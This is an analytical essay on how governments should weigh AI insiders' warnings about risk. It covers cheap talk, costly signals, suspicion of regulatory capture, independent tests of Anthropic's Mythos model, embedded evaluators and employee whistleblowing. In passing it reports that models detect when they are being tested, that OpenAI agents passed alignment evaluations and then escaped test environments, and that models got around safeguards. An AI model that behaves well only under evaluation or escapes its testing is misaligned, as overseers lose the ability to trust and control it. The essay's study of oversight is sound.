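His view matters more because he now co-chairs the presidential science council and so shares responsibility for the report on AI risks that Trump has requested from it. He already regards many of the warnings as lobbying, and Trump himself has called talk of AI endangering humanity a "HOAX".

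Advocates of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, complain more specifically that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful models of this kind and would both gain if governments restricted them, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* explains. Amodei argues that a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model or update its safeguards after releasing it. He may well be right, but Anthropic also competes with these models. The French developer Mistral, which has an obvious interest too because it releases open-weight models, has warned about a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

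Amodei had defended the company earlier in August, in a post answering Baker's podcast comments. He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI later endorsed a version without those provisions.

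The exemptions for small companies are the stronger part of this defence. Sacks could say that a rich company would pay for two tests a year if its rivals could not afford them, so support for strict rules is consistent with his theory. Support for rules that exempt small rivals is much less consistent with it. But these exemptions do not help a large developer of open-weight models, so it is still reasonable to suspect self-interest when rules would burden such a developer.

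The distraction and capture charges also conflict. Kayser-Bril thinks the warnings helped companies escape regulation, while Sacks thinks they are meant to bring it about. Companies could have wanted different things in Brussels in 2023 and in Washington in 2026, but a critic who makes both charges about the same warning needs to explain which outcome the company wanted.

### When suspicion spreads to the assessor

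The charge of capture threatens an official assessment more than the other charges do because it concerns the government as well as the companies. Suppose the official hears the warning, recalls that the same company lobbied for a testing body, and suspects that the body serves the company. She decides that her initial trust in the assessor should have been 30% instead of 50%. The table shows her conclusion in each case.

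| What the official takes into account | Belief in grave risk | Trust in the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| The report alone | 17% | 34% |
| The report and an informative warning (ratio 3) | 38% | 41% |
| The report and a marketing-driven warning (ratio 1.2) | 20% | 35% |
| The report and a marketing-driven warning, with suspicion of capture | 16% | 19% |
| The report and an informative warning, with suspicion of capture | 32% | 23% |

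With both marketing and suspicion of capture, her trust falls to 19%. Almost all of the drop comes from the suspicion, since her lower initial trust and the report would have brought her to 18% without any warning. She ends up slightly less worried than if the insider had said nothing, because her lower trust in the report reduces her worry more than the warning raises it.

A self-serving warning is therefore merely uninformative unless it reduces the official's trust in the assessor. An informative warning can also reduce that trust. In the last row, the official becomes more worried about AI but trusts the assessor much less.

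Whether she is right to be suspicious depends on what the company can influence. Lobbying for a testing institute does not give a company control over the results. AISI designs and runs its own tests, and a company's publicity does not affect whether its model can break into a simulated network.

Because testing is voluntary, companies have some control over which models the testers see. A company could use this to hide a dangerous model, but would find it much harder to make a harmless one look dangerous. An official who worries about this influence should be more suspicious of a reassuring result than of an alarming one.

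### Counting the same evidence twice

Suspicion is more justified when an assessment relies on what developers have told its authors. Suppose a government report combines the institute's own tests (likelihood ratio 2) with interviews with a developer's staff (likelihood ratio 3). If the two are independent, their combined ratio is 6, which raises the official's belief in grave risk from 10% to 40%.

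The same staff then publish an open letter repeating what they said in the interviews. The official should stay at 40%, because she has already taken their testimony into account. If she treats the letter as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 3 again and reaches 67%. The letter and the report agree partly because they have the same source, so they confirm each other less than they seem to.

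Von der Leyen's 2023 speech, in which she repeated the statement on extinction, is a simple example of this. Someone who had already read the statement learned from the speech that the Commission's president took the idea seriously, which is useful for predicting European policy, but learned of no new evidence about AI.

Written disclosures from developers can create the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who work outside government, based their grades largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. They also used a survey, which only five of the nine companies completed. Government reviewers who rely on published research face similar limits. When developers write much of the available evidence, even a careful, independent review may add little to their account.

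Shared evidence also affects how much of a report the official should discount when she doubts a developer. If she concludes that the staff would have given the same interviews whether or not the risk was grave, she should set aside their testimony and keep the tests, which on their own would raise her estimate from 10% to 18%. Returning to 10% would discard sound measurements just because they appeared alongside that testimony. But she can make this correction only if the report separates what its authors measured from what developers told them.

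## The view that acts and tests count, and words alone do little

People who hold the first two views try to judge how much an insider's words are worth. Those who hold a third view think officials can mostly skip that question, because they can look at what a company gives up and what independent testers measure. They expect governments to do little during years of warnings, then act quickly once a developer makes a real sacrifice or officials can check its claims.

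### Cheap talk and costly signals

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel set out the theory of cheap talk, meaning messages that can be sent without expense or penalty whether or not they are true, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They showed that such messages can be informative when both sides want similar things, but become vaguer as their interests diverge and eventually carry no information.

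Suppose an official wants to match the strictness of AI rules to the danger, with both measured from 0 to 100 and every level of danger equally likely. A developer knows the danger but always wants rules 10 points stricter than she does, perhaps because they would burden its rivals more. She can't trust exact figures from the developer, because it would inflate them. But it can credibly tell her whether the danger is above or below 30. She then sets the rules at the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 30, the developer wants rules of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. It therefore prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie. If it wants rules 25 or more points stricter than she does, it can't credibly tell her even this much, and she should ignore whatever it says.

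If the developer wants rules 10 points laxer instead, the dividing line moves up to 70 and "high" means 85 on average. A warning from a company that dislikes regulation therefore conveys more than one from a company that wants it, as with the biased advisers discussed earlier.

A costly signal is an act so expensive that the sender would be unlikely to take it if the message were false. It works only if the act costs a liar more than it costs an honest sender. In another invented example, a developer could earn $500 million by selling a new model. If the model is dangerous, selling it would also bring $400 million in lawsuits and lost customers, so withholding it costs only $100 million. If it is harmless, withholding it costs the full $500 million. If a reputation for caution is worth $200 million, only a developer with a dangerous model gains by withholding it, so an official who sees a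 company withhold a model can infer that the danger is real.

Some individual warnings are costly too, such as a resignation that forfeits shares. An executive's speech usually isn't.

Officials can also rely on a claim they can check. If a company says its model can break into a corporate network, officials can build a practice network and let the model try. The company's reasons for making the claim then no longer matter much.

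### "Trust but verify" in California

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest policy statement of this view. A group of academics wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom asked them for advice in September 2024. They based their recommendations on the motto "trust but verify". They wanted companies to publish more about their systems and independent evaluators to check what the companies published.

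Bommasani and colleagues concluded that disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can distort the evidence it discloses. They drew on two industries that had misled the public. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

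Unlike those companies, which hid a danger, AI developers are announcing one. The argument still applies to them, because an evaluator who can catch a company understating its risks can also catch one exaggerating them.

Bommasani and colleagues saw some value in insiders' words. They noted that developers have the fullest information about their own models and recommended legal protection for whistleblowers. They also warned against waiting for harm. Researchers had known for years that the early internet was insecure when, in 1988, a graduate student's program compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Even then, policymakers mostly dealt with individual incidents instead of changing the underlying design. A government that followed the California report would therefore start checking early, including with simulations, and might act before anyone was hurt.

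### What Anthropic withheld, and what testers found

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes how the company instead offered the model to launch partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could fix their systems first.

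The announcement therefore combined a warning with an apparent sacrifice and a claim that others could test. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026), published on 14 April, said that the first results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) backed up Anthropic's claims. In 3 of 10 attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The model failed on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems.

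AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The earlier version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much extra searching. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, used the model, it found one minor flaw and raised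 four false alarms.

The tests supported one half of Anthropic's claim and left the other half in doubt. Anyone who simply trusted the company, or dismissed the announcement as marketing, would have missed that difference.

### From dismissal to an executive order

The Trump administration had paid little attention to earlier warnings. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, by a columnist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes a speech Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris in February 2025. Vance said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors.

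Three days after the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks, according to GZERO Media. Administration officials met Amodei on 17 April. By early May the White House was opposing Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, the American testing centre, examine their models before release.

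On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were considering an order requiring developers to prove models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug". Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that Hassett named Mythos as the first model of this kind.

The order officials drafted was much milder. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked version in which developers could ask the government whether a model was powerful enough to qualify for review, and could then give officials access up to 90 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and one clause stated that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

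Trump was due to sign it on 21 May in front of the companies' leaders. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called him that morning, and the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before its start. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary review could become a licence in practice. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A source in Frazier and Rozenshtein's account said more bluntly that Trump hates regulation and saw the order as "just something doomers wanted".

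He signed a revised order on 2 June. Lawfare calls its text nearly identical to the leaked draft, and NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* identifies the cut from 90 days to 30 as the biggest change. The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) places this early access before release to trusted partners, although many reports described it as a preview before public release.

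Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with securing the shorter window and the voluntary terms, against officials who wanted a mandatory scheme. The leaked draft was already voluntary, so Sacks had either won that argument before 21 May or had less influence on the terms than Axios' source thought.

### What moved the White House

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* cites two officials who said senior aides had persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely. Susie Wiles, his chief of staff, had worked with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to revive the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had also told the administration that their models would only become more powerful. Trump eventually felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day window.

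Words mattered in this account, though the people who persuaded Trump were mostly his own aides. Bessent had been pressing the issue for weeks. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he was privately frustrated by the government's slow response to the risk to banks and infrastructure. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Wiles was receptive to Bessent's concerns, and one source said the private sector trusted him as "a sober actor". Anthropic, by contrast, was fighting the administration in court at the time.

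It is less clear what convinced Bessent and his colleagues. Anthropic's statement alone probably didn't, because AI companies had been making alarming statements for years and the administration had dismissed them. The bank meeting took place before AISI published its results. But an official told The Daily Beast that the administration had known about Mythos since February, so officials may have seen evidence of their own well before the public announcement.

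Withholding the model probably made the warning harder to dismiss. It also gave officials a reason to deal with Anthropic, since agencies that wanted the model had to ask for it. GZERO Media suggests this may explain why the White House took a friendlier tone after meeting Amodei.

The US government also tested the model. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) gives a more cautious account from an unnamed official, who said the model had found weaknesses within hours during an exercise by agencies to probe their own defences, but did not say it had exploited them. If this test took place before 2 June, it could have been the strongest influence on the order,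 but its date is not public and the officials who spoke to WIRED did not mention it.

A classified test also counts as a test only for people who can see the results. When Warner repeated what the NSA's director had told him, other senators could not examine the exercise and had to decide whether to believe the two men. For those senators, the account was closer to another warning than to AISI's published figures.

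Some of the pressure had nothing to do with Mythos. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that a related testing framework for government systems was already in preparation before the model appeared. Voters were turning against AI and data centres, and more than 60 Trump allies, including Steve Bannon, had asked for mandatory tests. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) also points to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, and to other cases of AI models getting around their safeguards. Neither the order nor the White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions Mythos.

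Most likely, officials took the cyber risk seriously because Anthropic had a model with demonstrable abilities and was refusing to sell it widely, and the industry then largely determined how far they went. Someone from the national security world told Rinehart that "no one cared about AI until Mythos" (*The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, 2026). That fits the third view. But Anthropic's words also had some effect, because without them officials would not have known why it was holding the model back or what to test it for.

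Officials also changed their beliefs more than their actions. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, expresses doubt that the order changed much in practice, because most leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI.

Ten days after signing it, the administration took much stronger action over a more specific claim. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. The Commerce Department then barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic said the government believed it knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company thought the flaw was narrow and no worse than those in models already on the market. Officials could check whether the method worked, but they and Anthropic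 still disagreed about how much it mattered.

Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for the restriction. If LeCun was right, the warnings hurt Anthropic. But they were a costly signal only if Anthropic expected that kind of harm when it issued them.

### A claim that outsiders could check in days

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November 2026 depended much less on trust. The company published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found about lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. One presents a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The proof-checking program Lean verified the proofs.

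The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might need 2^1,024 steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2^100. This is a huge theoretical improvement, but the algorithm could still be far too slow to use.

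A headline about an AI that had learned to break encryption could easily have caused alarm, but the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, examined the work within days. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two main American standards for lattice cryptography. NIST, the agency responsible for both, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

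Other experts could examine the mathematics, so nobody had to decide whether Anthropic was frightened or looking for publicity. NIST's reassurance also came with a second opinion from the panel, which readers could consult if they suspected the agency of protecting its own standards.

This speed would be hard to match for most warnings about AI. Cryptographers already agree on what it means to break a code, and a theorem doesn't change between tests. But the proofs did not settle how quickly the attack will improve, which is a matter of expert judgement. The panel expects it to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to codes designed to resist quantum computers.

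### Evaluators inside the companies

Many warnings concern events inside a company that neither AISI nor a panel of cryptographers can easily observe. In autumn 2026, two developers began giving outsiders access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to that of its own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

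In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These terms are a real improvement on earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already said that outside assessments should help confirm the company's safety claims. But when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. OpenAI did provide a version of the model without its usual restrictions and let METR read the model's unedited reasoning. METR warned that its estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended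 heavily on its own analytical judgements.

An earlier review shows why it helps to have someone check the evidence separately from the conclusion. In a February risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence Anthropic presented, but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. In METR's judgement, an official who relied only on Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion from evidence that did not support it.

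Embedded evaluators could do the same for alarming claims. If a company's staff say that AI now does much of its research, METR's evaluators may be able to inspect the work and check whether this is true. A government institute could then cite METR's findings instead of relying on the company's employees.

The comparison with bank examiners is limited because American examiners work for the government and have a legal right to inspect, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A company's power to redact or delay findings also makes evaluators' silence harder to interpret. If OpenAI's evaluators publish nothing about a new model for two months, readers can't tell whether they found nothing, are still working or are waiting because the company asked them to. The White House's September accord with developers includes outside auditors, but it is also voluntary.

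### When withholding is good publicity

Withholding Mythos Preview may have cost Anthropic less than it seemed, which would make it less convincing as a costly signal. The company gave its partners up to $100 million in free use, but it also set prices of $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Its first customers included some of the world's richest companies. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump killed his own AI order* that on 2 June Anthropic extended access to another 150 organisations, and later that month it released Fable 5, a related model, to the public. So it gave up general sales for roughly two months.

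The White House also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve many more customers, which Anthropic denied. If the White House was right, the company gave up even less.

In the invented example, a developer with a harmless model would not withhold it, because it would lose $500 million in sales to gain a reputation for caution worth $200 million. If that reputation were worth $600 million, the developer would withhold the model whether or not it was dangerous, and an official would learn nothing from the decision. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI, while preparing to sell shares, announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest features at first. Investors could take this as a sign of prudence or of a very impressive product.

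Publicity probably makes withholding a model weaker evidence of danger, but still evidence. Suppose an official starts with a 10% estimate that a model is gravely dangerous, and thinks a company would withhold a dangerous model 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the company withholds the model, her estimate rises to 47%. If she instead thinks the prospect of publicity would lead the company to withhold a harmless model 40% of the time, her estimate rises only to 18%.

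A good independent test keeps its value in either case, because publicity can't change the result. The third view is therefore stronger on tests than on acts.

### What tests leave open

Test results can go out of date quickly. AISI's first report on Mythos Preview was accurate, but within weeks a newer version of the model had overtaken its results. The simulations also lacked active defenders.

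Forecasts based on tests are even shakier. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat the faster trend. Over two years, the first estimate implies an eightfold increase and the second about a 34-fold one, though AISI presents neither as a prediction. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks of 8 hours or more, so these tests can no longer show how much better the next model is.

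People also have to choose what to test and what to do about the results. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that she worried the administration wanted evaluations as "another political tool". That worry is hard to resolve when tests are classified, because outsiders can't see whether officials applied the same standard to a company they like and one they are fighting in court.

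The most serious insider warnings are mostly about systems that do not exist yet. AISI can test whether a current model will break into a practice network, but it cannot test a model that a company has not trained yet or observe a loss of control that may never happen. Officials who want to prepare for such dangers have to rely partly on somebody's judgement. They can ask for the reasoning behind a forecast and check the parts that concern present systems, such as how much research AI already does inside a company, but they cannot check the rest, and they may doubt the motives of the people who made it.

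## What it costs insiders to warn

When officials have to rely on an insider's judgement about future AI, they can at least ask what the insider lost by speaking. A warning is hard to dismiss as marketing if the insider lost money or a job by giving it. But a large loss mainly shows that the insider is sincere. Critics such as Seymour already accept that insiders are sincere, but doubt that they know enough to justify their fears.

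### What people have given up

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that he had thought general AI was decades away but had come to expect it sooner. This change of mind makes his warning more informative. Hinton was 75 and said his age was part of the reason he left, so the lost salary probably mattered little to him. The greater loss was to his own legacy, since he told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work.

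People leaving OpenAI at that time risked far more money. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that the company was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, even though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After Piper's report, Altman apologised. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from the promise.

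Kokotajlo kept the money in the end, but he expected to lose it when he refused to sign, so his refusal is good evidence that he was sincere. The agreements also barred former staff from revealing the agreements' existence, so an official who heard few complaints about OpenAI could not tell whether its former employees were satisfied or bound by contract to stay silent.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked AI companies to stop enforcing such promises, to create an anonymous way of raising concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Those four evidently thought that using their names would harm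 them, but anonymity made their testimony less useful because readers could not check their jobs or shareholdings.

Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026. He had been there for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any equity vested, Axios reported. The company was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Someone who only wanted attention could have posted the same warning two months later, after some of the shares had vested. Coxon did keep his shares in OpenAI, though he criticised that company as well.

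An Anthropic researcher wrote in his resignation post that "neither company is acting responsibly," referring to OpenAI and Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. He urged researchers at both companies to consider calling for different conditions.

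Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. His decision to give up shares is therefore evidence that he believed his forecast, but not that he had seen something outsiders had missed.

He was more specific on 5 October, when he testified voluntarily to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he repeated his prediction and then described his last months at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself. He said AI now wrote most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". An outside evaluator with access to a company's records could check that claim.

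Some of the testimony also affects how far officials should trust government tests. Coxon had told Axios that models detect when someone is testing them. Kokotajlo told the council that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face hack had earlier received "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which are tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. If both men are right, a reassuring result from a body like AISI deserves less weight, because the model may have behaved well only during the test. An alarming result loses much less weight, since a model trying to pass a test has little reason to misbehave in it.

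Kokotajlo testified under subpoena, as did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. A subpoena makes it harder to accuse a witness of seeking attention. But the council chose whom to call, and both men were already critics of their former employers.

### When the employer agrees

Signing "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 was much less risky, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Few employees at those two companies could have expected to lose their jobs for signing, though some may have had private reasons to hesitate.

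Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety teams at Anthropic, took a somewhat greater risk when they publicly supported parts of Coxon's account without resigning. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Marks, who stressed that he was speaking for himself, said that more senior employees at AI developers were more worried. Few companies would want potential shareholders to read such statements. But Anthropic presents itself as the developer most concerned with safety, so its staff probably have less to fear from making them than OpenAI's staff had in 2024.

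An employer can approve one statement by its employees and still punish them for other things they do. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Wang had coined the word "pacing", according to a letter the three sent to the company's safety leaders. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three believed OpenAI had punished them for speaking about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face hack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR.

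OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said that each had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, NPR reports. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email, and that she could not get the IT department to remove access she had once needed for work.

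Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the investigation. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may believe their former colleagues and become more cautious about talking to evaluators. That would weaken outside assessments, because METR relies on employees to explain what the company's records mean.

What insiders give up to warn the public does not seem to determine how much attention their warnings get. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post, which got more than 100 million views within days, to two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who led safety research at OpenAI, got 6.1 million views for his complaint in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma got about 1 million in 48 hours when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that the world was in peril. Leike and Sharma were safety specialists, whereas Coxon had worked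 on training models.

Lichtenberg suggests that voters' growing hostility to data centres had made people more receptive to Coxon. He also cites the availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views a warning gets doesn't show whether it is true.

### Fear of crying wolf

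Few insiders resign or lose shares over a warning, but any of them can look foolish if nothing happens. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies of the fear of looking foolish, with 5,342 participants. In the first study, 397 Americans imagined they were experts who saw a 5% chance that a deadly new virus would emerge within three years. They could urge society to spend $10 billion on a vaccine, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous.

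Participants rated their likelihood of warning on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 4.56 if the warning was public and 5.25 if it was anonymous. Their concern about being blamed averaged 4.12 for public warnings and 2.90 for anonymous ones. Fear of blame discourages some people, but the gap in willingness to warn is about a ninth of the scale's range, and people whose names would be public still leaned towards warning.

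Another study tested whether people are especially afraid of warning about unlikely disasters. Its 539 American participants imagined a coming storm. Some read that it had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people and others that it had a 99% chance of killing 1 million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same. Participants rated how willing they would be to give up a quarter of their monthly income to warn anonymously. Average willingness was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one. The 381 Chinese participants who answered the same questions were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity in both cases.

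Caviola and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 498 elected local policymakers in the United States to imagine alerting the public to a threat to their municipality's revenue. The policymakers preferred anonymity more strongly when the threat was a 1% chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99% chance of losing $1 million, though the averages differed by only 0.27 on a five-point scale.

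The researchers also surveyed 500 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents were more worried about being criticized for warning of an unlikely but severe AI risk (average 3.56) than for warning of a likely but moderate one (2.96), even though the survey described both risks as equally important to prepare for. The question measured worry, not whether respondents would stay silent, and many people who publish at these conferences do not work for AI developers.

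Participants were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only ones doing so and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence. They were much more willing to speak if others already had. Their fear was partly well founded, because people, even judges and lawyers, mistakenly judged a warning as less justified if the disaster did not happen. Warners kept more of people's trust if they had said clearly that the disaster was unlikely.

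A warning that AI could cause human extinction has most of the features that discourage people from speaking out. It is speculative, and many who give it think the disaster probably will not happen. Few colleagues had joined Hinton when he gave his warning in 2023, while those who signed the July 2026 letter late were joining more than a thousand others. Signing late was therefore easier, which makes a late signature weaker evidence for officials.

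All of this comes from imagined situations, and people may behave differently when their own careers are at stake. They may also be more afraid than they need to be, since *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* reports that people overestimate how much being wrong in public will harm their reputation. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that people who see real dangers in AI may also keep quiet because a false alarm would discredit later warnings.

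### Who stays silent, and who speaks

If fear keeps some worried employees quiet, public warnings understate how many people inside the companies are concerned. But those who speak may be unusually alarmed, or unusually willing to put up with criticism. Some of the scientists interviewed for *Public backlash against science communicators* said that in their own fields, colleagues had withdrawn from public debate after attacks, and the most visible scientists were the ones prepared to endure hostility.

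Both effects can occur at once. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 10 think there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, 40 think it is 5% and 50 think it is 1%. Only the first 10 are worried enough to speak. An official who assumes that everyone else is relaxed will overlook the 40 who put the chance at 5%. An official who takes the speakers' 30% as typical will overestimate the company's average, which is 5.5%.

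An anonymous survey of all staff would correct both mistakes if most people answered. It could also test Marks' claim that senior people are more worried. Caviola and colleagues recommend anonymous systems that publish experts' estimates and arguments with some information about their expertise. A government institute could run such a survey itself, which would give its readers better evidence than a count of signatures.

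### Warnings that stay inside

Some of the most useful warnings were made privately. Months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried an investigation by The New York Times. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly when people reported problems.

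These emails are hard to explain as marketing, because the employees were not writing to investors, customers or legislators. They described a specific weakness, and the models later escaped from the kind of testing the employees were worried about. A body that tests finished models might never discover this kind of weakness, which lies in how the company supervises its own experiments.

Even so, hindsight may make the emails look more impressive than they were. Journalists had a reason to look for warnings that came before a famous failure. If OpenAI's staff send hundreds of messages about possible problems each year, a few will precede a real problem by chance. An official would need to see the other messages, including those about tests that went well, to know how much weight to give the next warning.

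Turner told the New York City Council about another warning that stayed inside a company. He had opposed a deal between Google and the Pentagon, which he said contained no restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He sent Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, who Turner said had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Outsiders learned of Turner's objections only when he resigned and went public, too late to affect the deal.

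### What the law protects

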